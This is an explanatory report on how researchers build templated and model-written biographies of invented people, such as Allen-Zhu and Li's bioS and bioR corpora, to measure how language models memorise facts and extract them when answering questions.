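# Templated and model-written biographies of invented people as tests of how language models store facts

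## Why train language models on people who do not exist?

Synthetic biographies are short life histories of people who do not exist. Researchers generate thousands of them and train language models on them to study how the models store facts and when they can recall them. A language model is a neural network that predicts text piece by piece, and it stores what it learns about the world in its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The best-known corpora of synthetic biographies come from *Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2023), a series of controlled experiments. The part on knowledge storage appeared at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2024. Other groups have since reused or adapted the biographies.

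### The trouble with real facts

A present-day language model can probably answer correctly when asked where Abraham Lincoln was born. It may have been trained on a biography of Lincoln and extracted the birthplace from it when asked, or its training data may have included a quiz page with the same question and its answer, which it is now repeating. Only the first would be evidence that the model can get a fact out of a text. The second is an instance of contamination, the presence of test questions in the training data, and the two cases can't be distinguished from the model's answer alone.

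In a footnote, Allen-Zhu and Li reject the idea of deleting the question from the training data and training again. Their objection still holds, because a filter that catches the question may still miss a similar one ("Which city did Abraham Lincoln grow up in?"), a more complex version in French, or a garbled one such as "Where Abraham Lincoln birth in?".

In 2023 this was an argument about what the training data might contain, but there is now direct evidence. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched the public training data of the model Olmo 3 for items with the same content as a test problem but different wording. They then ran filters published by several AI developers over these duplicates, and no single filter removed more than 6.5% of them. The duplicates were programming problems, so the percentage may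 not apply to questions about birthplaces. But the weakness is general, because most of these filters look for matching strings of text, and a paraphrase has different strings.

Developers now deliberately put questions like the French one into training data. *K2-Horizon* (2026), the technical report on a family of open models, describes a training corpus that includes question-and-answer pairs generated from web documents, and translations of such pairs into nine languages, among them French. The developers filter for test questions by looking for shared runs of eight tokens (a token is a word or a fragment of one), but they state that this will not find paraphrased or translated items.

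Even if a researcher could rule out contamination by guaranteeing that a model had never seen the question, it would still be unclear how often the model had seen the fact. Kirchenbauer, Mongkolsupawan and colleagues (2025), in *FictionalQA*, name this as a central obstacle to studying how models memorise facts. Researchers can count how often a person's name occurs in a corpus, and some have correlated that count with a model's accuracy, but the name may occur many times without, say, the person's birthplace, and the birthplace can be stated in many ways.

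A language model's test scores do not measure how much it has stored. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in a later part of *Physics of Language Models*, give the example of two Llama models, one ten times the size of the other. The larger scores 63.6% on a test of world knowledge and the smaller 48.9%. The larger model may still hold more than 1.3 times as many facts, because the test covers only a sample of questions, and nobody has measured their difficulty in units of information.

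### What invention makes possible

Using invented people avoids these problems because the experimenter starts from the facts and writes the text afterwards. Each fact is a triple of name, attribute and value, called a fact tuple, such as (Anya Briar Forger, birth city, Princeton). Many questions in ordinary knowledge tests break down into the same form; Allen-Zhu and Li's examples include (*It Happened One Night*, director, Frank Capra). Fact tuples leave out much of what people mean by knowledge, such as explanations and arguments, but they can be counted.

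The experimenter picks each person's details at random and gives each person a unique full name, so no web page can supply the answers and the success rate of guessing is known. If birth cities come from a list of 200, each equally likely, a model with no information about a person will be right about once in 200 tries. The experimenter also chooses, and therefore knows, how many exposures each fact gets. An exposure is one occurrence of a fact in training, whether or not the wording is new. One pass over real data can include many exposures to the same fact. Allen-Zhu and Li suggest that a single pass through Wikipedia might expose a model to the capital of the United States a thousand times, and a single pass through a large web crawl a million times.

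Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, add another reason for using such biographies, which is that the facts are atomic: none follows from the others. A model asked for Lincoln's birthplace might reason its way there from other things it holds about him. Anya Forger's birth city has no connection to her university or her major, so a correct answer must come from storage. (The original corpus has one exception, since the city where a person works depends on the employer.)

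Invented biographies make it possible to separate two abilities that ordinary tests mix together. Memorisation is reproducing the training text token by token, while extraction is answering a question about a fact that appeared in training only inside a biography. A model that continues "Abraham Lincoln was born in" with "Hodgenville" may only have memorised a sentence. It has to separate the fact from the wording of that sentence to answer "Which city was Abraham Lincoln born in?" if it was not trained on that question. Zucchet and colleagues contrast memorisation with "knowledge", and Kirchenbauer and colleagues refer to verbatim and factual memorisation, but the distinction is much the same.

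### The basic experiment

Allen-Zhu and Li invented 100,000 people with six attributes each: birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and city of work. In the simplest version, they wrote one six-sentence biography for each person. One begins "Anya Briar Forger was born on October 2, 1996" and goes on to describe her birth in Princeton, her Communications major at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and her job at Meta Platforms in Menlo Park.

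They then trained a small model of 124 million parameters on all the biographies, starting from random parameters, so that it brought no earlier reading with it. This first and longest stage is pretraining, and the task in it is next-token prediction. The model receives the beginning of a text and assigns a probability to every token that might come next; training then adjusts the parameters so that the token which did come next becomes more probable. Written out, the quantity that training reduces is

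L = −Σ log P(tᵢ | t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁),

where tᵢ is the i-th token of a text and the sum runs over all tokens of all texts. Nothing in this formula mentions facts or questions. The model gets credit for "Princeton" after "She spent her early years in", and it gets the same credit whatever route led it there.

During pretraining, the model processed each biography about 540 times. The experimenters then fine-tuned it, which means they continued training it on a smaller, more specialised set of texts. These texts were questions and answers, such as "What is the birth city of Anya Briar Forger?" with the answer "Princeton, NJ", and they covered only half of the people. The experimenters tested the model with questions about the other half, the held-out people, whose biographies were in the pretraining data but who were not in any of the training questions. An answer counted only if it matched the correct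 one exactly.

The training data has to include questions about some of the people, because biographies alone don't teach a model to answer questions. The test has to use questions about the other people, because once a model has trained on the questions about a person, a right answer about that person may be simple repetition, as it may be with Lincoln.

The outcome was lopsided. After pretraining, the model predicted the tokens stating people's attributes with more than 99% accuracy, so it had memorised the biographies. Full fine-tuning then brought it to nearly perfect answers on the half of the people whose questions it had seen. On the held-out people its accuracy was close to zero for most attributes. (Birth date, which came first in every biography, was a partial exception.)

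The evidence is against several simple explanations for this failure. The model had learned what kind of answer each question required, or at least could answer half of them. Its size was not the problem, because a model with 682 million parameters failed in the same way after 1,350 passes over the biographies. Fine-tuning might have overwritten what the model stored during pretraining, so Allen-Zhu and Li also tried LoRA, a lighter method that freezes the original parameters and trains a modest number of additional ones. Accuracy on held-out people rose only slightly. A model may therefore memorize a text perfectly and still be unable to use the facts in it.

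### Mixed training

In that experiment, the model trains on biographies first and questions afterwards, which resembles the way developers build many chatbots. Allen-Zhu and Li also used mixed training, in which the model trains on everyone's biographies and the questions about half of the people together throughout, with the same test. In their main version of mixed training, questions made up 80% of the training text, and each stretch of 512 tokens contained only biographies or only questions.

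Mixed training does produce extraction, but Allen-Zhu and Li are somewhat suspicious of this success because of the order in which the model learned. It first picked up facts from the questions about the training half. Its accuracy on those people's biographies rose next, and only later could it answer questions about people it had seen only in biographies. The researchers compare this to a pupil who studies to pass the test, working back from old exam papers to the textbook. They also point out that 80% is far more question-like text than real training corpora contained. The first Llama model, for example, took 2% of its training tokens from the question-and-answer site StackExchange.

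*Understanding Fact Recall in Language Models* (Zhang, Heinzerling and colleagues, 2025) later found the same contrast between the two procedures, using 10,000 invented people and three existing models of roughly 3 to 4 billion parameters, already trained on a great deal of ordinary text. Models trained either way stored the biographies, but those given mixed training scored more than 38 percentage points higher on questions about held-out people. Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference to the model's internal states. Under mixed training, a biography and a question about the same fact tend to put the model into similar states, so the question can retrieve what the model stored from the biography. When the questions come later, the two kinds of text push the model in different directions.

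The complaint that mixed training is unrealistic is somewhat weaker than it was in 2023. *K2-Horizon* includes question-and-answer pairs alongside ordinary web text during pretraining. Their share is still far below 80%, but this is a diluted form of mixed training, so results from the strict biographies-first procedure may describe such a model less well.

### Looking inside with a position probe

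Allen-Zhu and Li use what they call a position probe to investigate why extraction fails, since question-answering accuracy mainly shows whether it succeeds.

Next-token prediction rewards a correct prediction regardless of which earlier information the model uses to make it. If every biography gives the birth date, birth city, university, major and employer in that order, a model predicting "Meta Platforms" can use Anya Forger's name or the four other facts about her. The lists behind the corpus allow 67,200 birth dates, 200 cities and 300 universities, or about four billion combinations, so among 100,000 people a combination of the three will almost always belong to only one person. A model could therefore learn that whoever was born on that date in Princeton and studied at MIT works for Meta. It would predict the employer perfectly without ever connecting it to the name, which is the only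 information a question provides.

The probe distinguishes these cases by testing how early in a biography the employer can be read from the model's internal state. The experimenters freeze the pretrained model, feed it a biography, and record that state at six points, each just before an attribute first appears. In the small model, the state is a list of 768 numbers. They then train a linear classifier, which does little more than take weighted sums of those numbers, to identify each of the six attributes from the state at each point, giving up to 36 tests. They describe the probe as nearly linear because they also allow a very small adjustment to the layer that turns tokens into numbers. If the classifier can identify the employer at the first point, when the model has read the person's name but no attributes, the model has linked the employer to the name. If it succeeds only just before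 the employer appears, the model is probably relying on the sentences in between.

A classifier this simple can miss information that is present in a more tangled form, so a failed probe shows that the fact is not easy to read off, but not that it is absent. Allen-Zhu and Li also allowed small adjustments to the body of the model and reported no significant gain.

### Models or biographies?

The 99% and near-zero results came from a corpus with one biography per person and the sentences always in the same order. Few real people are written about this way. Texts about a celebrity vary in wording and order, and even an obscure person's biography need not begin with a birth date. So the failure might reveal something about language models in general, or it might result from how two researchers happened to write the biographies.

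Lee, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledge Acquisition During Pre-training?*, note that Allen-Zhu and Li and a second group, which inserted fictional facts into the training of a larger model, reached conflicting views on how much paraphrasing helps. The disagreement could come from the different texts the two groups used, though their training procedures also differed.

Researchers produce these texts in three main ways. In a templated corpus, a program inserts each person's facts into prewritten sentences; Allen-Zhu and Li's bioS is the standard example. In a rewritten corpus, such as their bioR, a language model writes each biography from a list of the person's facts. In an invented-fact corpus, the language model also makes up the facts. For FictionalQA, it invented events, including the people and places involved, and then wrote news articles, blog posts and encyclopedia entries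 about them.

Templated biographies are still widely used. *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* (2025) mixes them into ordinary web text, and *Where Knowledge Collides* (2026) uses them to give a model contradictory facts about the same person. Kirchenbauer and colleagues consider even the Allen-Zhu and Li biographies that involve a generative model "quite templatic". Any finding from these corpora might not hold if the same facts were worded differently.

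## How is each kind of corpus built, and what can be measured on it?

Allen-Zhu and Li used the same 100,000 invented people for both of their corpora. A program filled in templates to write the bioS biographies, and a language model wrote the bioR ones. Anya Briar Forger, for example, has the same birth date, university and employer in both. If a model learns the two corpora differently, the cause could be the wording or anything the language model added, but not the listed facts.

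### Drawing up the people

To invent a person, the program picks a first name from a list of 400, a middle name from another list of 400 and a last name from a list of 1,000. This allows 160 million full names, and the program draws again if a name is already taken. It then picks a birth date, one of 200 US cities, one of 300 US universities, one of 100 majors and one of 263 employers. Every option on a list is equally likely, and these choices are independent of the name and of each other. The city of work is the city of the employer's headquarters. Birth years run from 1900 to 2099 and days from 1 to 28, so every combination of month and day is a valid date.

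Some of the biographies are odd, such as one that gives Carlos Jameson Stokes a birth date in November 2088 and a past job at United Airlines. Allen-Zhu and Li did no fact-checking, because their models had no earlier training data that such a biography could contradict.

Since the experimenters know the lists, they can calculate how much there is to learn about each person. In their capacity experiments, Allen-Zhu and Li count it in bits. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question with even odds, and a choice among n equally likely options carries log₂ n bits. An employer is therefore worth log₂ 263, or about 8 bits, and a birth date about 16. With the other attributes and a choice between two pronouns, the total is

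log₂(2 × 67,200 × 200 × 300 × 100 × 263) ≈ 47.6 bits

per person, not counting the name. The city of work adds nothing to this total. It is also easier to guess than the rest: 13.7% of the companies have their headquarters in New York, so a model that always answers "New York" will be right 13.7% of the time.

### Filling in templates

For bioS, Allen-Zhu and Li prepared six sets of sentence templates: 46 for birth dates, 49 each for birth cities and universities, 52 for majors, 47 for employers and 48 for cities of work. The program picks one template from each set at random and inserts the person's details. By default, the six sentences come in that order. The first sentence gives the person's full name, and the other five use pronouns. The average biography is 73.0 tokens long.

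The number of different biographies that the program could write about Anya is easy to work out. In the fixed order it is

46 × 49 × 49 × 52 × 47 × 48 ≈ 1.3 × 10¹⁰.

Six sentences can be arranged in 6! = 720 orders, so letting the order vary as well raises the number to about 9.3 × 10¹². Allen-Zhu and Li round each set to 50 templates and write the total as 50⁶ × 6!, which is about 10¹³.

The basic corpus of 2023 uses one of these biographies per person and repeats it. For the capacity experiments of 2024, Allen-Zhu and Li had the program choose new templates and a new order at every exposure. Over 1,000 exposures, the chance that any biography of Anya repeats is then about one in 19 million. With about 50 templates per attribute, each sentence about her birth city appears about 20 times, but as part of a different biography each time.

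Both versions are called bioS, which can mislead anyone comparing results. In the 2023 experiments, the version with a single repeated biography is "bioS single", and it produced the near-zero extraction described above. The version with new text at every exposure is "bioS(N)", where N is the number of people. In a third version, "bioS-simple", the program draws the templates and their order once per person and then keeps them. Part 4.1 of *Physics of Language Models* (2025), which compares model architectures, uses the biographies from Allen-Zhu and Li and again selects sentences at random for every exposure.

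### Restating the same facts

Knowledge augmentation means stating the same facts several times in different words, in a different order or with a different way of referring to the person. Allen-Zhu and Li define three augmentations and apply them separately and together.

multiM gives each person M entries and chooses the templates afresh for each. In one entry Anya "was born on October 2, 1996", and in another she "came into this world" on that date. Where the first has her spending her early years in Princeton, the second has "She originated from Princeton, NJ". The facts do not change, and neither does their order.

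permute shuffles the sentences. In the published example, Anya's biography opens with Princeton, and her birth date comes only in the fifth sentence. The full name moves to whichever sentence is now at the front. A number after the word gives the count of shuffles, so "single + permute5" means five arrangements of the same six sentences.

fullname puts the full name in place of every pronoun. The biography then reads "Anya Briar Forger originated from Princeton, NJ", followed by "Anya Briar Forger dedicated her studies to Communications", and so on to the end. It makes for tiresome reading, but each sentence now identifies its subject without help from the one before.

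With M set to 2 or 5, the combinations make 15 augmented versions of bioS besides the basic one. Allen-Zhu and Li count only seven versions of bioR in their companion paper on using stored facts. They did not apply permute to bioR because a language model already varies the order of the facts when it writes.

The model received the same amount of training on every version of the corpus. In the basic corpus, it saw Anya's only biography about 540 times. With five entries, it would see each about 108 times, so it would still see every fact roughly 540 times, or slightly fewer if the entries are longer because they repeat her full name. So when extraction improves with multi5 or permute, as it often does, the reason is not that the model saw the facts more often.

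### Asking a language model to write

For bioR, Allen-Zhu and Li generated the biographies with the 30-billion-parameter version of Llama 1, a language model from Meta. Each prompt contains a request for a 50-word biography of a named person, followed by that person's facts in short sentences. The wording varies between prompts, so a person "was born and raised in" a city in one and "originated from" it in another. bioR therefore also uses templates, but they are in the prompts given to Llama rather than in the training text.

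Llama sometimes left out a fact. When it did, the experimenters sampled again until all six attributes were present.

Anya's bioR biography describes her as a social media strategist and a marketing manager at Meta Platforms. She has a degree in Communications from MIT, was born in Princeton on 2nd October 1996, grew up there, and later moved to Menlo Park to join Facebook. She also reads a lot and loves to travel. The model that wrote the biography added the job title, childhood and hobbies without being asked to.

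Allen-Zhu and Li publish both the prompt and the resulting biography for another person, Nicole Kevin Pratt, so we can separate what they requested from what Llama supplied.

| Content of Pratt's biography | In the prompt? |
|---|---|
| Born on January 25, 1977 | Yes |
| Born in Baltimore | Yes |
| Graduated from Haverford College | Yes |
| Degree in Management | Yes |
| Works at Procter & Gamble | Yes |
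| Lives in Cincinnati | Partly: the prompt has her working there |
| American, a business executive | No |
| Joined the company in 2000 as an assistant brand manager | No |
| Held leadership positions in brand management, marketing and sales | No |
| Became a vice president in 2019 | No |
| Has a husband and three children | No |

The text runs to over 90 words, not 50. Llama invented a career and a family, and it also changed one of the facts it was given. In the prompt Pratt works in Cincinnati, but in the biography she lives there. Likewise, Johnathan Charles Wade works in Northbrook in his prompt but "resides" there in his biography. The resampling step evidently accepted both, so it seems to have checked only that the value was present, not that the sentence used it correctly. A model trained on Wade's biography could fail to learn where he works.

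Llama also added more to some biographies than to others. Wade's biography adds little to the request except that he is a successful insurance agent. In his biography, Hunter Bennett Kenny, born in 2033, presides over the student council, graduates with honours and works as an intern for Senator Chuck Schumer.

Biographies average almost the same length in the two corpora, 72.3 tokens in bioR and 73.0 in bioS. The bioS biographies contain only the six listed facts and the phrases around them, while the bioR biographies use some of their length for other details, such as husbands and hobbies.

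Building a large corpus takes much less computation with templates than with a language model. For the capacity experiments, Allen-Zhu and Li had Llama 2 write 40 biographies of each person. For one million people this came to 22 GB of text, which they compare to the size of Wikipedia. They stopped there with the model-written corpus, bioR, but extended the templated one, bioS, to 20 million people. A program can generate templated biographies during training, whereas a language model has to write its biographies beforehand, and training then reuses them. At 1,000 exposures per fact, each of the 40 versions appears 25 times. To provide a new text at every exposure for one million people, Llama 2 would have to write a billion biographies, or roughly 550 GB.

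In their 2023 experiments, Allen-Zhu and Li considered bioR the harder text, so they used a larger model and trained it for longer. The bioR model had 302 million parameters, more than twice as many as the bioS model, and was trained for about 1,000 passes over the data, nearly twice as many. The difference between a bioS score and a bioR score in those experiments therefore reflects model size and training length as well as wording.

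### What templates make measurable

A program that fills in a sentence template can record which tokens make up the inserted value. In "She spent her early years in Princeton, NJ", only the last few tokens carry a fact about the person. Allen-Zhu and Li add up the model's prediction loss over only these tokens to estimate how many bits it has stored. An average over the whole text would largely reflect how well the model predicts stock phrases like "received mentorship and guidance", which contain no information about anyone.

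The loss on a value measures recall only if the preceding text identifies both the person and the attribute. Some templates don't meet this condition. In *Formality is Favored*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2024) study how a model chooses between contradictory biographies, and one of their examples is "In Toronto, Canada, Olivia Hamilton was born on October 13, 1921". Even a model with a perfect memory of Hamilton would have to guess "Toronto", because her name comes afterwards. This isn't a problem in their experiment, because they test the model on separate short statements.

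Zucchet and colleagues rebuilt the corpus so that the biographies themselves could test a model's knowledge throughout training, because fine-tuning the model on questions at every stage would have taken too much compute. A language model helped them write 25 templates for each attribute. They made sure by hand that the person's name and the type of attribute always come before the value, as in "James Frida Zhu is a native of Shanghai", so that predicting the value tests whether the model knows that fact about the person. The name appears in every sentence, and the order of sentences is random. They inserted the values after tokenizing the text, so that a full stop could not merge with a year into a single token.

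Their main measure is the attribute loss. Write v for the value of attribute a, and v₁, v₂, … for its tokens. For a biography with six attributes,

attribute loss = (1/6) Σₐ Σⱼ −log P(vⱼ | all text before vⱼ).

The inner sum runs over the tokens of one value. Because a sum of logarithms is the logarithm of a product, the inner sum equals −log of the probability that the model assigns to the whole value. Zucchet and colleagues do not divide by the number of tokens in a value, so that the loss is easier to compare with that of a model that has no information about individuals.

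A model that has learned the lists of possible values but nothing about individuals can do no better than assign each value its overall frequency. Its expected loss is the entropy of the values, which is log n for n equally likely options. Zucchet and colleagues call the average of these entropies across attributes the no-knowledge baseline, and a model whose loss is below it has learned something about particular people. For 100 majors the entropy is 4.6, using natural logarithms. A model that gives the right major a probability of one half has a loss of 0.7, and one that gives it 99% has a loss of 0.01. Their lists contain 800 cities for both birthplace and current location, 200 universities, 100 majors, 500 companies and about 74,000 birth dates, so the average baseline across all six attributes is about 6.8.

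The model could still have memorized a sentence word for word. To rule this out, Zucchet and colleagues train on 20 of the 25 templates for each person and test on the other 5, with a split that varies from person to person. For example, the model may have read "is a native of" hundreds of times about other people but never about James Frida Zhu, and it is then tested on him with that wording. If they had withheld the same five templates for everyone, a poor score might have meant only that the wording was unfamiliar.

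This measure is sensitive and takes little compute, but it differs slightly from testing whether the model can answer a question. The model could still identify a person by the other facts in the biography, as it can in bioS single, so a loss below the baseline does not show that the name alone would retrieve the value. The random order and the repeated name should discourage this, since no particular fact reliably appears earlier in the text. Zucchet and colleagues also report an attribute accuracy, which counts a value as correct only if the model predicts all of its tokens correctly.

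### Finding the facts in free prose

In a rewritten corpus, the experimenter still has the list of facts but no record of where each one is in the text. A search for "Massachusetts Institute of Technology" would miss Anya's university, because Llama's rewrite has "MIT". A looser search may return false matches. Kenny's biography mentions New York three times, in the name of his university, in the title of the senator and as his present home, but he was neither born nor employed there.

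Even after the experimenter has located a value, the loss on it may not show whether the model has stored the fact. Pratt's biography calls her vice president of "P&G Global Business Services" before it names Procter & Gamble, so a model that can expand the abbreviation will easily predict her employer without having stored anything about her.

Testing with questions avoids the problem of location, but a correct answer can be worded in more than one way. Under Allen-Zhu and Li's exact-match rule, a model that has read "MIT" in a biography and answers "MIT" gets no credit, because the expected answer is the full name. The model can learn to write names out in full from the fine-tuning questions, but then the test depends partly on that skill. A language model can grade the answers instead, though its mistakes then affect the score. *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*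 uses an 8-billion-parameter Llama model this way in a test on real-world facts, to judge whether each answer means the same as the reference.

The unrequested facts are harder to account for because no list of them exists, and nobody has counted how much information they add. The 47.6 bits per person cover Pratt's six attributes but not her three children, although predicting that detail also lowers the training loss. According to Allen-Zhu and Li, the additions usually differ from one rewriting to the next and take up some of the model's capacity.

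Rewriting can also remove facts. *Data Mixing* includes a second corpus, WikiBio, made from the first paragraphs of 274,768 real Wikipedia biographies. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model paraphrased each paragraph ten times, with instructions to keep all essential information. In the published example, about an American actress, the original gives 1999 as the year she took on one of her main roles, but none of the ten paraphrases includes that year. Two paraphrases identify a "breakout role", which the original does not, and they name different roles. An experimenter therefore can't assume that each fact appears ten times or that the paraphrases agree. The researchers test WikiBio only on dates of birth. They kept only biographies that included this date and explicitly asked for it in the paraphrasing prompt.

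### Designs in between

Many corpora borrow from both methods. The main corpus of *Data Mixing*, called SynBio, resembles bioS but is much plainer. It drops the city of work, which leaves five attributes, and has five templates for each. Every sentence includes the person's name, and the program picks new templates and a new order each time, so each person has 5⁵ × 5! = 375,000 possible biographies. To test a model, the researchers give it the start of a sentence, such as "Gracie Tessa Howell's birthplace is", and check whether it continues with the right value. All five templates also occur in training, so a model that has gone through the corpus a hundred times has probably read that exact sentence about twenty times. The test therefore measures memorisation, not extraction, as this report uses those terms. That is enough for the researchers' purpose, because they study when a small model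 learns the biographies at all from a mixture with ordinary web text.

Li and colleagues move further towards natural prose by making each template a complete biography. With help from GPT-4, they produced 50 templates for each of several styles, including newspaper reports, scientific reports, social media posts and novels. Sentences in these biographies can refer to one another, and each can hold several facts. But sentences from different templates can no longer be combined, so there are only 50 possible texts per person and style, compared with trillions in bioS.

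*Where Knowledge Collides* builds its corpus, SynWikiBio, by the same process with GPT-4o, but replaces the names of places, universities and companies with strings of random letters. It does this because its experiments start from models already trained on a great deal of ordinary text, which could already have associations with real cities or universities. One of the invented people, Niels Cavalli, comes from Actm, studied at the University of Ukopnwm and works for Ivlpfv International. The researchers also checked the invented names against OpenWebText, a public collection of web pages similar to the training data of GPT-2, and removed any that occurred there.

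The random names also simplify measurement, because each one begins with a different token. After "University of", the fragment "Uk" is enough to identify the university the model is predicting. In bioS, several University of California campuses share their opening tokens, so the first token is much less informative. However, the random-name corpus describes a small and rather artificial world. A blind guess at the university is right 4% of the time because there are only 25, and the attributes are not fully independent because people always work in the field they studied. A model also may not store "Ukopnwm" the way it stores "Princeton".

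A language model can also do less of the work. *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025) uses GPT-4o and Faker, a program that produces realistic fake data, to build a network of invented people. The network has 39 kinds of relation, and a language model wrote three templates for each. Some relations, such as spouse and sibling, hold in both directions, and others come in pairs, such as parent and child. This is closer to real life, but the facts are no longer independent of each other. For example, if Anya is Carlos's sister, the corpus need not state separately that the two are siblings.

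*FAME* (2025) is a rewritten corpus of biographies of fictional actors and directors in five languages. For each biography, a program draws 20 facts evenly from outside lists, because a language model would tend to choose stereotypical ones. A language model then writes the biography from these facts, and the pipeline turns each fact into a question that contains the person's full name.

Pure templates remain common in studies that use the biographies as a tool for investigating something else. *Language models struggle with compartmentalization* (2026) states the facts about 15,000 people both as biographies and as questions with answers, in ten phrasings each, to test whether the two formats compete for space in the model. *Toward Open Weight Models Without Risks* (2026) uses 400 people with four attributes each and includes all 24 possible orders of the four sentences, which removes order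 as a clue.

The table lists the corpora whose people, wording and models can be compared. "From scratch" means the model started from random parameters.

| Corpus | People | Attributes | Wording | Order | Model trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| bioS single, Allen-Zhu and Li | 100,000 | 6 | About 50 templates per attribute, chosen once | Fixed | 124 million parameters, from scratch |
| bioS(N), Allen-Zhu and Li | 10,000 to 20 million | 6 | The same templates, new choice at each exposure | Random at each exposure | 1 million parameters and up, from scratch |
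| bioR, Allen-Zhu and Li | 100,000 | 6, plus additions | Llama 1 | Up to Llama | 302 million parameters, from scratch |
| Zucchet and colleagues | Varied | 6 | 25 templates per attribute, written with a language model | Random at each exposure | 44 million parameters, from scratch |
| SynBio, *Data Mixing* | 320,000 or 1.28 million in the main runs | 5 | 5 templates per attribute | Random at each exposure | 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters, mostly from scratch, with web text |
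| Li and colleagues | 1,000 | 5 | 50 whole-biography templates per style, written with GPT-4 | Set by the template | Llama 2, 7 billion parameters, already trained |
| SynWikiBio, *Where Knowledge Collides* | 2,000 | 6 | Whole-biography templates, made with GPT-4o | Set by the template | Four models of 1.2 to 4 billion parameters, already trained |
| *Toward Open Weight Models Without Risks* | 400 | 4 | Short templates | All 24 orders | 180 million parameters, already trained |

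## Do templated and rewritten biographies give the same results?

In 2023, Allen-Zhu and Li ran most of their extraction experiments on both the templated corpus bioS and the rewritten corpus bioR. Models failed under the same conditions on both, and the same changes to the training data helped. Where the models could answer questions at all, they scored about ten percentage points higher on bioS. It is hard to say how much of that gap comes from the wording, because the bioR models were larger and trained for longer.

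### Scores on held-out people

Under mixed training, one biography per person is enough for extraction on either corpus. The models correctly answered 86.6% of the questions about held-out people on bioS and 77.7% on bioR. A model that had learned only the lists of possible answers would score about 2.7%, nearly all of it from answering New York for everyone's city of work.

These scores are averages over six attributes, so a drop of 53 points on a single attribute would be enough to produce the gap of 8.9 points. Rewritten prose may therefore not be harder to learn from in general. The drop could be in city of work, since Llama sometimes changed the place where a person works into the place where the person lives. Abbreviations such as "MIT" could also explain it, because of the exact-match rule.

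When the questions came only after pretraining, accuracy on held-out people was 9.7% on bioS single and 10.0% on bioR single. Both models had memorised their biographies.

The close match between 9.7% on bioS single and 10.0% on bioR may be a coincidence. On bioS single, the model gets 33% of birth dates right, probably because the birth date always comes straight after the name. Birth dates contribute 5.5 of the 9.7 points. City of work contributes another 2.3, although the model's 13.8% accuracy there is no better than always answering "New York". The other four attributes together add less than 2 points. In bioR, the birth date has no fixed place. All four Llama biographies that Allen-Zhu and Li print begin with the person's job or studies and give the birth date later. The 10.0% on bioR may therefore come mostly from other attributes.

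It is also unclear which version of bioS to compare with bioR single. Llama wrote one text per person and varied the order of the facts between people. The closest templated version is single + permute1, in which the program shuffles each person's six sentences once. Accuracy on that version is only 4.4%, lower than on the rewritten corpus. The larger model and longer training could explain the difference. So could Llama's tendency to start with the job, which would often put the same attribute near the name, whereas a random shuffle does not.

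A similar mismatch arises when each person has several biographies. On bioS, giving each person five biographies in the fixed order raises accuracy from 9.7% to 41%, and shuffling the sentences in those five raises it to 96.6%. Allen-Zhu and Li report that additional biographies also help on bioR. But Llama changes both the order and the wording each time it writes about a person, so bioR multi5 is closer to bioS multi5 + permute than to bioS multi5. Anyone who compared bioR multi5 with bioS multi5 would attribute to Llama's prose an improvement that comes partly from reordering.

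Allen-Zhu and Li use the better pairing in an experiment that adds a second group of 100,000 people. Each person in this group has five biographies, with shuffled sentences in the templated case, while the original people still have one each. They trained the models on the biographies of both groups and then on questions about the second group. Accuracy on questions about the original people rose from 4.4% to 86.8% on bioS and from 10.0% to 76.3% on bioR. Templates lead by 10.5 points, close to the gap under mixed training.

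| Training procedure | bioS version | Accuracy on bioS | bioR version | Accuracy on bioR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed | single | 86.6% | single | 77.7% |
| Questions afterwards | single | 9.7% | single | 10.0% |
| Questions afterwards | single + permute1 | 4.4% | single | 10.0% |
| Questions afterwards, with the second group | single + permute1 | 86.8% | single | 76.3% |

### Larger models and longer training for bioR

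The bioS model has 124 million parameters and was trained for 80,000 steps, while the bioR model has 302 million parameters and was trained for 150,000 steps. Each step covers 96 sequences of 512 tokens, so the models processed about 3.9 billion and 7.4 billion tokens respectively. Training computation grows roughly with parameters times tokens, so the bioR model used about four and a half times as much.

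The ten-point gap probably understates how much harder bioR is to learn from, because the model trained on bioR was larger and trained for longer, which usually helps. This is only a presumption, since a larger model and more passes made no real difference to extraction on bioS single, and there is no published run of the small model on bioR for comparison.

In one comparison, Allen-Zhu and Li trained a 682-million-parameter model for 1,350 passes over bioR single, matching the size and training length of the model that failed on bioS single. The bioR model also failed, whichever fine-tuning settings they tried.

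This is good evidence that the failure does not depend on templates. It doesn't help much in judging which corpus is harder, because both models score too low to differ much. A matched comparison under mixed training, or with several biographies per person, would be more informative, because scores are high enough to differ in those settings.

A lack of general reading practice evidently doesn't explain the failure on bioR. A model trained from scratch on short biographies might never learn enough English to understand Llama's prose. Allen-Zhu and Li tested something close to this by taking half of the training text from Wikipedia and books and half from bioR single. The model's English improved, but it still struggled to answer questions about the people.

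The choice of Llama as the writer seems to matter less. Allen-Zhu and Li state in a footnote that larger language models, and later Llama 2, gave similar results because paraphrasing is a simple task, but they give no accuracy figures for this comparison. Comparing language models also doesn't isolate the effect of replacing templates with a language model. To do that, an experimenter would have to train identical models for the same number of steps, give each person the same number of texts in both corpora, match the variation in sentence order, and stop the language model from adding or altering facts.

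### What the probes find

Position probes provide evidence that does not depend on how the model words an answer. Just after the person's name, the probe identifies the first token of the major 4.7% of the time on bioS single, against 4.0% for guessing, and 100% of the time on multi5 + permute. Allen-Zhu and Li report very similar results on bioR, where the probe can also identify the attributes earlier in the text when the biographies are more varied.

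However, results at the first measuring point, just before the first listed attribute, are not quite comparable between the two corpora. In bioS, the model has read the name and a stock phrase such as "was born on" by that point. In bioR, it may also have read details that Llama invented. For example, Johnathan Charles Wade's biography describes him as a successful insurance agent before naming his employer, the insurance company Allstate. A probe that identifies Allstate at this point could be using his occupation rather than his name.

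A second probe avoids this difficulty because the model's only input is a person's full name. It uses the same kind of classifier, applied to the model's state at the end of the name. On both corpora, this probe is markedly more accurate when the biographies are more varied. On bioS, its accuracy also closely tracks question-answering accuracy. If the classifier can't identify the employer from the name alone, the model can rarely state it even after fine-tuning on questions.

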